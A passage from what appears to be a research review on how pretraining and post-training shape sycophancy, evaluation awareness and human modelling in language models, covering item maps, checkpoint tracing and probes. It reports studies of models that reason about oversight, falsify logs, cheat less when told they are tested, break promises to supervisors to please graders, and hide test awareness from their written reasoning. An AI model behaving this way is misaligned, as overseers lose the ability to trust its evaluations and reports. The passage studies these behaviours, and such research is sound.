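Two models that yield equally often on average can yield on different questions. Huang and Cai call a model's pattern of yielding across questions its item map. In the cookie story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3 8B's chance of dropping the planted verdict from 12% to 94%. For Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base, the chance rose from 49% to 60%. The researchers chose this story because the models differed so much on it, but the item maps of sibling models generally had little in common.

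To measure this, they predicted a released model's item map from another checkpoint. They started with that checkpoint's answers without pressure, since a shaky answer may flip whoever objects. Then they added the checkpoint's own item map and calculated how much of the remaining squared error disappeared on questions they had held out:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error using unpressured answers and item map}}{\text{error using unpressured answers alone}}$$

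A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the item map added nothing. For capitulation to a stated opinion, the results were:

| Predicting from | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Own SFT checkpoint | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sibling model | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

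For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a sibling route. A simple readout of the activations improved some predictions from base models and siblings, by up to 0.26, but the model's own route still gave the best predictions.

The OLMo 3 results also suggest that later training can overwrite an item map. The Instruct route starts from the Think route's SFT checkpoint, which already had most of the final Think model's pattern, but the finished Instruct model shares little of that pattern.

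The item map can help auditors with limited time. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which Tülu 3 70B's DPO checkpoint yielded most, and 90% of them were also in the released model's top fifth. The overlap was 50% for a sibling model's list and would be 20% for a random list.

Reinforcement learning directly from the base gave very different results. For five OLMo 3 7B models trained this way, the base predicted 0.33 to 0.94 of the item map, pooled over all 13 of the user's lines. It predicted most for the models trained on mathematics (0.94) and code (0.91) and least for the one trained on instruction following (0.33). This fits the imitation account, under which automatic checks should leave existing behaviour largely unchanged. But the range falls to 0.05 to 0.76 with the chat template, so the evidence depends on the prompt format. Another possible explanation is that these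 runs changed the model less than a full post-training route does.

Pretraining can contribute to the item map even when $I$ is low, because $I$ excludes whatever the unpressured answers predict on their own. At some pretraining checkpoints, those answers alone predicted 30% to 45% of a released model's item map, so the base model does carry information about which answers are easy to dislodge.

The comparison with siblings has a more serious gap, because a sibling differs from the model in both recipe and seed, whereas the model's own DPO checkpoint is its direct ancestor and shares its random choices. Repeating the same recipe with another seed might also produce a different item map, in which case part of the difference now attributed to the route would be due to chance. Itzhak and colleagues found that the bias scores of their own models, averaged over three seeds, correlated only 0.49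 and 0.59 with those of the released models trained on the same datasets. Differences in the training method may explain part of that, but the result is still reason enough to repeat at least one route with another seed before attributing an item map to its recipe.

The base mattered most for cognitive biases and little for item maps, but the two studies measured different things. Itzhak and colleagues compared complete profiles, while Huang and Cai first removed whatever the unpressured answers could predict. Huang and Cai also didn't test whether the same route produces similar item maps on different bases, although the Llama 3.1 grid would allow that test.

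### Why three studies of sycophancy disagree

Yang and colleagues concluded that pretraining and SFT establish most sycophancy. Yao and colleagues attributed deference to pretraining and capitulation to post-training, while Huang and Cai usually found both before post-training. All three studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so we can compare their methods on identical weights:

| Study | First answer | User's message | Prompt format | Result |
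|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Model's own, if correct | A rebuttal in favour of a wrong answer | Plain text | Gave in to 59% of rebuttals |
| Yao and colleagues | Model's own, if correct | An objection that names no alternative | Chat template | Dropped at most 20% of answers at any level of firmness |
| Yao and colleagues | Model's own, if correct | "I think the answer is X" | Chat template | Switched about half the time |
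| Huang and Cai | Planted, both true and false | An opinion for the other verdict | Role tags or chat template | Dropped 6 or 13 points more verdicts than after a neutral remark |

The same model looks very sycophantic or hardly sycophantic depending on the test. Only Huang and Cai subtract the flips that happen without pressure, which helps explain why their figure is so far below 59%. The prompt format matters too, since the chat template doubled their figure for this model but lowered capitulation on factual claims from 39 to 26 points for OLMo 3 7B's base model.

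Planting the first answer can make a base model look more willing to capitulate. When both verdicts are planted, one of them usually contradicts the answer the model would have given. If the user then disagrees with that verdict, the model may switch because it is returning to its own answer, not because it is giving in. Using each model's own correct answers avoids this, but then checkpoints again face different questions.

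The number of options probably matters too. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested resisted bare objections less well on a dataset with two options per question, where "that's not right" points to the other option much as if the user had named it. Huang and Cai used two verdicts throughout.

The effect of a post-training route can change direction with the subject of the questions. In OLMo 3 7B, the Instruct route lowered capitulation on moral accounts but raised it on factual claims, from 39 to 50 points. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) warns against treating sycophancy as a single property of a model, because it found that models rarely concede claims they can easily check.

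The studies also differ in what they call a base model. The SmolLM3 "base" that Yang and colleagues use predates mid-training, while their OLMo 3 base has already been through it. The choice of base can reverse a conclusion. On moral accounts, OLMo 3 7B's capitulation was 0.24 before mid-training and 0.54 in the released base model, and the Instruct route then lowered it by no more than about 0.15. Training after the first pretraining stage therefore increased capitulation overall, even though post-training reduced it relative to the released base.

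Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure, and the two findings can both be true. The finding that capitulation is largely absent from base models concerns a model's own correct answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions, and rests on three base models, none of them OLMo 3. The finding that capitulation usually precedes post-training concerns planted verdicts and counts mid-training as part of the base. Some of its 30 lineages share a base, so a result that holds for most lineages may not hold for most bases.

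The table can't show how much each choice contributes, because the studies differ in several ways at once. Repeated tests of the Llama 3.1 8B base model would show this if they changed the first answer, the user's message, the control and the prompt format one at a time, and they would need no new training.

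## Following a behaviour across reinforcement-learning steps

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning shows how much a behaviour changed, but not when it changed or what else changed with it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during RLVR, but two checkpoints can't show whether it rose gradually or within a few dozen steps. Testing the checkpoints in between can show this, and it takes little compute if the developer saved them.

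### Running the study

Checkpoints should be closest together where the behaviour changes fastest, which is often near the start of a stage. If the developer saved too few checkpoints, researchers may have to rerun the training. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning, with a checkpoint every 25 steps, to trace how often the model mentions being tested.

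Every checkpoint should get the same prompts, sampling temperature, length limit and judge. More samples per prompt help less than one might expect, because replies to the same prompt resemble each other. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, took eight samples for each of 444 prompts but estimated the effective number of independent replies at about 200 for each point on their plot of five benchmarks. With 200 independent replies, a measured rate of 10% has a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% between two individual points on the plot could be noise.

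The behaviour should then be plotted twice, against training steps and against distance from the starting model. To estimate the distance of the model $\pi_t$ at step $t$, one samples replies from it and averages how much more probable they are under $\pi_t$ than under the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the same divergence that the RLHF objective penalises. The second plot is useful because a run can cover very different distances in the same number of steps. In the reweighting formula from earlier, increasing the reward's pull $\lambda$ changes the behaviour's rate by $\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(h, r)$ and the distance by $\lambda \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$, which gives

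$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]}{dD} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(h, r)}{\lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)}$$

For the model that starts out tailoring 2% of its replies, $h$ and $r$ are the same, so the slope is just $1/\lambda$:

| Pull of the reward ($\lambda$) | Tailored replies | Distance from start | Rise per unit of distance since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | |
| 2 | 13% | 0.14 | 78 points |
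| 4 | 53% | 1.38 | 32 points |
| 5 | 75% | 2.39 | 22 points |

If each training step adds the same amount to $\lambda$, the plot against steps shows the slow start and surge described earlier, while the plot against distance is steepest at the beginning and has no surge. A jump that disappears in the plot against distance means only that the whole model was changing quickly.

Longer replies tend to increase the distance, so researchers should also report it per token. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning still means what it did. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment by Black and colleagues in which penalising the distance made the stated reasoning unfaithful.

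Repeating the run with other seeds shows how much of a curve is due to chance. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports 60 reinforcement-learning runs of a small Qwen model, each lasting 600 steps, with the model answering 62 held-out prompts every 50 steps. The prompts came in the same order each time, yet one run ended with a model that claimed human-like feelings, another with a Party loyalist and another with a model that produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. The model chose its own rewards, which probably made the runs diverge more than a fixed reward would have. Still, averaging one run's results over more prompts doesn't show how much the curve would vary between runs.

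Zhong's experiment also shows the need to track control behaviours. Before training, the model always denied having feelings, while many later checkpoints claimed to have them. But many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, so Zhong also plotted the results without them. For human modelling, the controls should include reply length, the share of readable replies, accuracy on ordinary questions, and the same behaviour on prompts where nobody is judging.

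### What the shape of a curve can show

When a behaviour suddenly becomes more common, researchers can first check whether the developer changed the data, the reward or the length limit at that step. If nothing changed, they can restart the run with a new seed from a checkpoint shortly before the rise. If the rise returns at the same step, the training data or settings are the likely cause. If it comes much earlier or later, the model probably had to produce the behaviour by chance before the reward could strengthen it.

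None of this shows that the behaviour is new. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning about reward is very rare at first but comes to dominate when the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the tasks have to be. Geodesic, a research group, uses another toy model to illustrate a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which the starting point affects what reinforcement learning amplifies. So when a curve starts at zero, researchers should draw many more samples from the starting model to check whether the behaviour was already there. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could settle the matter more firmly in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* because they pretrained a model on artificial symbol-rewriting problems, so they knew what it had learned from and could audit every step it wrote.

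If the behaviour goes along with slightly higher reward, we would expect it to rise steadily. Anyone with the replies from training can test this by comparing the rewards of replies with and without the behaviour, separately for each prompt. If there is no difference, the behaviour may be a side effect of something learned on other prompts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

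A fall in a behaviour's measured rate can mean that the model does it less, or that the measurement no longer detects it. This problem is especially serious for behaviours measured from the model's written reasoning.

### Reasoning about oversight in an OpenAI run

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed an OpenAI model's written reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. This part was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside a scenario's story. Metagaming includes remarks about how a task is graded and evaluation awareness, which here means the model says it is in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

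Stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although the model wasn't trained on such tasks. It stayed at zero on capability evaluations, which were hard engineering tasks, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test. The zero applies only to stated awareness of alignment tests, since the wider category of metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation.

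One possible explanation is that the model was writing more. Suppose that each thousand tokens of reasoning has a 2% chance of mentioning a test. Then 5,000 tokens would mention one about 10% of the time, and 20,000 tokens about 33% of the time, with no change in what the model tends to think about. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this in Log Falsification, an environment that tests whether an agent will falsify records to avoid penalties. Metagaming rose steadily there while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed roughly constant, so length can't explain that rise.

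Another check reversed the incentive. The model answered questions after learning that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In the counterfactual version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose over training in the first version but not in the second. Both versions mentioned an evaluation, so a stronger reaction to the word alone would not explain the difference. The model's reasoning depended on the consequences of its score, though this doesn't show that it was thinking about any particular person.

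The model probably came to reason this way more often, rather than gaining the ability to do so. According to a footnote in OpenAI's copy of the study, the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked afterwards. Of the five verdicts, this favours "amplified" over "created". More reasoning about oversight also did not always change what the model did. In an environment where the model gives one set of answers in private and another to a review board, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began.

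The vocabulary also changed during training. Words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on, and later often referred to oversight from outside the story. Finding them took extensive manual review. A keyword list built from early checkpoints would have missed part of the rise, and one built from late checkpoints could count early uses that had an ordinary meaning. An AI judge that reads the context is better, but someone should check its labels by hand at several points in training.

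The detailed evidence comes from one run, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent runs also showed a rise. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 as saying that stated awareness increased over that model's training.

### Less reasoning, or less of it said

Between the last checkpoint of this run and the released o3, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, and so had less cause to reason about oversight, or it may have learned not to put that reasoning into words. We would expect fewer statements about oversight and better actions in either case, so the rates can't show which explanation is right.

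Results from other environments don't resolve it. Metagaming fell only slightly in an impossible coding task, from 62.1% to 58.3%, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test with the deployment threshold. The later training evidently did not remove such statements everywhere, but it could have affected each environment differently.

A model can stop stating that it is being tested and still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned, through other training, to use Python type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3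 points. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also used type hints to estimate unstated awareness.

The drawback is that researchers must first train the marker into the model. A simpler test needs no extra training or written reasoning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a few days' work on released models.

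The same pair of prompts could be given to every checkpoint of a run. If the model mentions testing less often but the line changes its behaviour as much as before, it is probably responding to testing as much and only saying so less. If the effect shrinks too, that suggests the model is also responding less. However, a model may react to an explicit line about testing and still fail to infer a test by itself. Probes for evaluation awareness, covered in the next section, are another way to look for awareness that the model doesn't state.

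### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

Outsiders can't repeat the OpenAI study, but they can follow a behaviour through OLMo 3's training. Two of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, OLMo 3 Think and OLMo 3.1 Think, share a base model and post-training data. OLMo 3.1 Think had about three more weeks of RLVR, and mentions of being tested are nearly twice as frequent in its reasoning. Bharadwaj and Kirk traced this behaviour from the start of pretraining, using 444 harmful requests and jailbreak attempts from five safety benchmarks. An AI judge read the reasoning in all eight replies to each prompt.

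At the end of the main part of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned a test. The rate was high during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, then rose about 1.5-fold on average between steps 50 and 2,300 of RLVR. On Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, it rose 2- to 2.5-fold.

The pretraining figure of 1.2% is the rate only among replies that reached the marker for the end of the reasoning. The share of replies that reached this marker rose from 0% to 68% over pretraining. If none of the other replies count as showing the behaviour, the rate among all replies is about 0.8%. So even if the rate among replies that reached the marker had been 1.2% all along, a plot of all replies would have shown a rise from 0% to 0.8%, entirely because the model learned the format.

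Calculating the rate from readable replies alone isn't always better. If only 1% of a checkpoint's 3,552 replies were readable, a single mention of a test would produce a rate of nearly 3%. The plot should therefore show both rates.

The comparison also depends on which checkpoint counts as the end of pretraining. After mid-training and long-text training, the released base model already mentioned tests about 15% of the time, up from 1.2%. A later rerun on the checkpoints in between linked most of that increase to the long-text data. Using 1.2% as the base model's rate would therefore credit SFT with an increase that began before it.

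For SFT itself, the likely cause is imitation. Bharadwaj and Kirk applied their judge to the training replies for 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the SFT and the DPO data:

| Training replies | Written by | Mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| DPO, preferred | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

A model trained to imitate the first set would learn to mention tests without earning any reward for it. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so this could be another case of a reward's effects arriving by imitation. (The datasets belong to the 7-billion-parameter version of the recipe, so the shares for the 32B model may differ somewhat.)

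The DPO figures are harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because even the preferred replies mentioned tests less often than the SFT examples did. But DPO compares the two replies in a pair, and the preferred replies mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones. If mentions were independent within each pair, 7.9% of pairs would have a mention only in the preferred reply and 1.5% only in the rejected reply. On this basis alone, DPO should have made mentions more common. Perhaps mentions tended to occur with something else that DPO discouraged, such as a certain style of reasoning.

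The cause of the rise during RLVR is unknown because the replies from that stage aren't public, so outsiders can't compare their rewards. Scores on the five benchmarks rose and dipped at roughly the same times, which suggests a shared tendency, but the five results aren't independent confirmations because they all come from the same run.

Mentioning a test is also different from acting on it. Prompts that make a model mention a test often make it refuse anyway, so Bharadwaj and Kirk compared refusals between replies to the same Fortress question that mentioned a test and those that didn't. The difference seemed to grow during RLVR, but it varied a great deal from checkpoint to checkpoint.

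### A different judge, a different curve

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the same stages of OLMo 3 with 1,000 prompts from a benchmark of honesty, taking three samples of each. Their judge scored every output from 0 (no awareness) to 3, where 1 meant a weak or ambiguous sign and 2 or more meant at least explicit awareness. The table gives the share of outputs at each level:

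| Stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Think (after RLVR) | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

When any sign was counted, SFT raised the rate in both models, as in the other study. DPO raised it slightly in the 32B model, where Bharadwaj and Kirk saw a sharp drop. When only explicit statements were counted, the rate was highest in the base models and did not rise at any later stage. This comparison involves very few replies, about 16 of 3,000 for the 32B base model and 2 for its SFT checkpoint, and the base models answered without a separate reasoning phase. Still, nearly all of the apparent growth in this study consists of weak or ambiguous signs.

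The two studies used different prompts and different judges, so it's unclear which accounts for the conflict over DPO. Scoring responses to both sets of prompts with both judges would help answer this and would need no new training. The written signs were also a poor guide to the models' internal states. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation, prompt by prompt, between what a model stated and an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones.

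### When the grader is not a person

A model can reason more about graders without modelling humans more. For example, a model that works out which output format a test script accepts is predicting a program. In a forum discussion, Schoen agreed that the "grader" in such reasoning can't be identified with an actual human, and added that it doesn't seem to be some other human authority either.

A study of human modelling should therefore record whom or what each passage refers to. The examples here are invented:

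| Code | Example of reasoning | Counts as human modelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "The reviewer will prefer a confident summary" | Yes, if the inference affects the output |
| Learned judge | "The scoring model probably likes a polite tone" | Report separately |
| Program | "The unit tests expect a list" | No |
| Unclear | "They may be checking this" | Unknown |

Learned judges need their own code because a reward model trained on people's choices reproduces some of their preferences. A model that learns to predict the reward model's scores, including its errors, may indirectly learn something about people.

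Coders should also note whether the passage infers anything about the person. For example, "A reviewer will read this" mentions someone but attributes no belief or preference to them. It also helps to record what kind of test the passage describes, because the overall rate of evaluation awareness could stay flat while the mix of kinds changed. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On the Fortress prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the ability framing than with the boundary framing.

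Coders have to classify passages by context rather than by individual words, because o3's use of words like "watchers" shifted during training. They should see passages in random order without knowing which checkpoint produced them, and two people should independently code a sample. Passages that remain unclear should have their own category. If that category grows from 5% to 20% of replies while the "person" category stays at 3%, the results show more reasoning about oversight but don't establish that human modelling increased.

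Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid the coding problem by measuring behaviour. They took four checkpoints from the same o3 run and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, an automated grader preferred double quotes in code and users preferred single quotes. In the other copy's, the preferences were reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the first and second copies use double quotes, the grader's advantage over users is

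$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit}(R_1) - \operatorname{logit}(R_2)$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers measured this for three features of coding style and for every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law used as a control. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the others grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps between the other three changed comparatively little.

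The gap between users and leadership could stay flat even if the model became more sensitive to both by the same amount. The comparison with the EU law makes this less likely, since the model's sensitivity to a fictional regulation would also have had to rise by that amount. The flat gaps are also evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

The effect was larger when the conflict concerned honesty. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needs it to finish the work. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

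These results fit one part of the instrumental account, the claim that a model comes to track whatever gives the reward. They don't show that this run improved the model's understanding of people, because the grader in the documents was an automated process. The increase was also much clearer on some coding evaluations than on others. Reinforcement learning with human raters might produce a similar curve for tracking people, but this run can't show whether it would.

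## Probing for human states before and after tuning

A model can represent information that it never mentions, so researchers can train probes to look for it in the model's activations. If a probe can recover a character's belief from the base model, post-training didn't have to create that information. If the probe succeeds only after post-training, the representation may be new, or it may just have become easier to detect. To tell which, researchers need to check what the probe has learned and which activations it uses.

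### Training a probe on each checkpoint

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents what a character in a story believes. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in the other. We follow each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and label the text by whether Noor would believe the statement and, separately, by whether the statement is true.

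We run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. For Llama 2 7B, this gives a list $a$ of 4,096 numbers per text. The probe is usually a logistic regression,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that Noor thinks the statement true. We fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some of the texts and measure accuracy on the rest. All versions of a story should be on the same side of this split, because otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the story.

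Probes at different layers can differ a lot in accuracy. If we test every layer and report the best result, that result will be somewhat too high by luck, so we should pick the layer using a third set of texts or decide on it in advance.

We then repeat the procedure on each checkpoint with the same texts. Training a new probe each time tests whether a linear classifier can read the information from that checkpoint. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to a later checkpoint is a stricter test, because it also requires the information to lie in the same direction. If training has moved the representation, a new probe may succeed where the old one fails.

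### Four controls

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can typically fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, including a random one, so high accuracy on the training texts means very little. We can check whether held-out accuracy also comes from memorisation by giving each story a random label, using that label for all versions of the story, and training the probe again. Held-out accuracy should now be at chance. If it isn't, the probe is recognising stories that appear on both sides of the split.

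Another check on memorisation is to give the probe fewer parameters. We find the directions in which the activations vary most (their principal components) and train the probe on only the first 10 or 100 of them. If it does nearly as well as the full probe, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. If it does much worse, that doesn't show the full probe memorised, because the model could represent a belief in a direction along which the activations vary little.

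A probe may also succeed because the wording gives the label away. If all our statements named almond milk, the words "does not see" would be enough to predict Noor's answer. We can prevent this by using both kinds of milk:

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Noor thinks it true | Noor thinks it false |
| Noor misses the swap | Noor thinks it false | Noor thinks it true |

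A classifier that just adds up a weight for each word would score 50% on a balanced set of these texts. Most datasets are less tidy, so it's worth training a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the wording and uses no language model. *How High Is 0.6?* uses such a baseline as the "floor" in a normalised score:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. With a ceiling of 1, a probe accuracy of 0.80 gives $U = 0.5$ if the floor is 0.60, but only 0.09 if the floor is 0.78.

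The floor is the same for every checkpoint that reads the same texts, but it doesn't fully cancel out of a before-and-after comparison, because post-training could make the revealing words easier to read at the last token without improving any inference about Noor.

The last control is the choice of token to probe. Chat models are trained on a marker that ends the user's turn, and they may collect information about the message there because the reply comes next. A base model may have learned little about that marker. A probe at the marker could therefore improve after post-training even if both models represented the same information a few tokens earlier. It's safer to probe a token that both models saw often in training, such as the full stop that ends the message, or to average over the whole text.

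Whether a probe reads the last token or an average over all tokens can change the result. Heidari and colleagues used a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary chats in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The probe worked only in the earliest layers when it read the last token. When it read the average, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, but the probe scored ordinary chats as more test-like than the test prompts.

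A probe that is accurate on held-out data may still fail on other kinds of text. Anthropic trained a probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue had, including emotions that the character hid or had no occasion to express. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, against about 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran the probe over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have overfitted to peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

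### Beliefs in Llama 2 and Pythia

The story about Noor comes from a benchmark that Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, used to compare base and post-trained models. They trained probes on the final token's activations at every layer of two model families from 2023, Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion).

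Probes could easily detect whether the statement was true, with accuracy approaching 100% in most models and reaching 95% even in the smallest Pythia model. They detected Noor's view less accurately, at about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and 60% for Pythia 12B. Bortoletto and colleagues think Llama 2 did better than Pythia because it was pretrained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

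Accuracy on the character's beliefs rose with model size. Post-training also raised it, by up to 29% for Llama 2 7B and 26% for Pythia 6.9B. The post-trained Llama 2 7B was more accurate than the 13B base model. Post-training improved accuracy less in larger Llama 2 models.

The Pythia result is more useful for attribution. Llama 2's chat models were trained with both SFT and RLHF, so comparing them with the base model can't separate the effects of the two. The post-trained Pythia was only fine-tuned on open instruction datasets, so its gain didn't require RL on Pythia itself, though some of the example replies in those datasets may have come from models trained with RL.

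Memorisation doesn't seem to explain these results, because probes with less than a tenth of the parameters recovered most of the accuracy. The final version of the study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025), adds control tasks and concludes that the belief representations are structured and not just a by-product of spurious correlations.

They are also brittle. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered accuracy on the character's beliefs, and so did adding an irrelevant second statement. Specifying in the prompt that the statement referred to the end of the story usually lowered accuracy too, although the researchers had expected it to help. Stating the character's initial belief raised accuracy, perhaps because this put more of the answer in the text. Accuracy on what was actually true stayed high throughout.

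This brittleness can distort the before-and-after comparison. If post-training makes a model less sensitive to an odd prompt, a probe's accuracy on that prompt will improve even if the model is no better at working out what someone believes. Repeating the comparison with several prompts would show whether the gain depends on the wording.

Both model families are now old, and current base models have had far more pretraining. The trend with size within Llama 2 is weak evidence that post-training adds less to what a probe can read from these newer models. The results do show that a sizeable base model can carry a good deal of information about a character's beliefs before it is trained as an assistant.

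### Reading a user's traits

A character's beliefs are part of the story, whereas a user's age or education usually has to be inferred from how the user writes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes two kinds of probe for such traits in Llama 2 Chat 13B. For one kind, the researchers added an unfinished sentence after the user's message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its last token. For the other, they read at the end of the user's message itself. The table compares both with the text-only baseline from *How High Is 0.6?*:

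| Trait | Probe after the added sentence | Probe at the end of the message | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The role-played users' wording revealed their traits, so the baseline did about as well as the first kind of probe and slightly better than the second. Some of these cues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 Chat. When the baseline was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

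These accuracies therefore don't show that the model represents its user, but they don't show that it lacks such a representation either.

The dashboard researchers found that probe accuracy increased with layer depth, which they took as a sign that the probe was not just picking up the raw text. This is some evidence that the model processes the text in a relevant way, but the later layers may only be collecting revealing words from across the conversation at the token where the probe reads. Steering the model with these probes also changed its answers, and the text-only baseline has no bearing on that result.

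The study had no base model to compare with, so its results could not show where the user model came from, even if the evidence for a user model were stronger.

A better test would use conversations in which the revealing words differ between training and testing. Other results in *How High Is 0.6?* show how well this can work. Its probes for whether a statement is true were trained on number comparisons and reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations. The text-only baseline was at chance on the same test (0.49), so the wording can't explain the probes' success.

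Probes of user traits have done poorly on the same kind of test. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes' macro-F1 scores, which give each possible answer equal weight, were 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Random guessing would average about 0.34 at best across the study's 13 traits, which have two to six possible answers each.

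### Using the model's own guesses as labels

The labels in that test were unusual because they recorded how the model represented the user, not who the user really was. Such labels suit the study of human modelling. If a 40-year-old writes like a teenager and the model represents them as one, a probe that outputs "teenager" is correct.

To get these labels, Holmov and colleagues gave a model a real conversation followed by a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They varied the wording and the order of the options and averaged the answer probabilities. Belief self-distillation then works as follows:

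1. The model reads the conversation without the question, and a learned map compresses its activations at the last token into 128 numbers.
2. A copy of the model gets the question without the conversation.
3. A second learned map adds the 128 numbers to the copy's activations.
4. Training adjusts only the two maps, so that the copy's answers match those the model gave when it had the conversation.

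The copy gets all its information about the conversation, including the user, from those 128 numbers. On natural conversations, probes trained on the compressed numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68, close to the 0.70 to 0.72 of probes trained on the full activations. Both kinds of probe did far better than the probes trained on explicit cues. Part of that advantage is expected, since they were trained and tested on the same kind of conversation and label.

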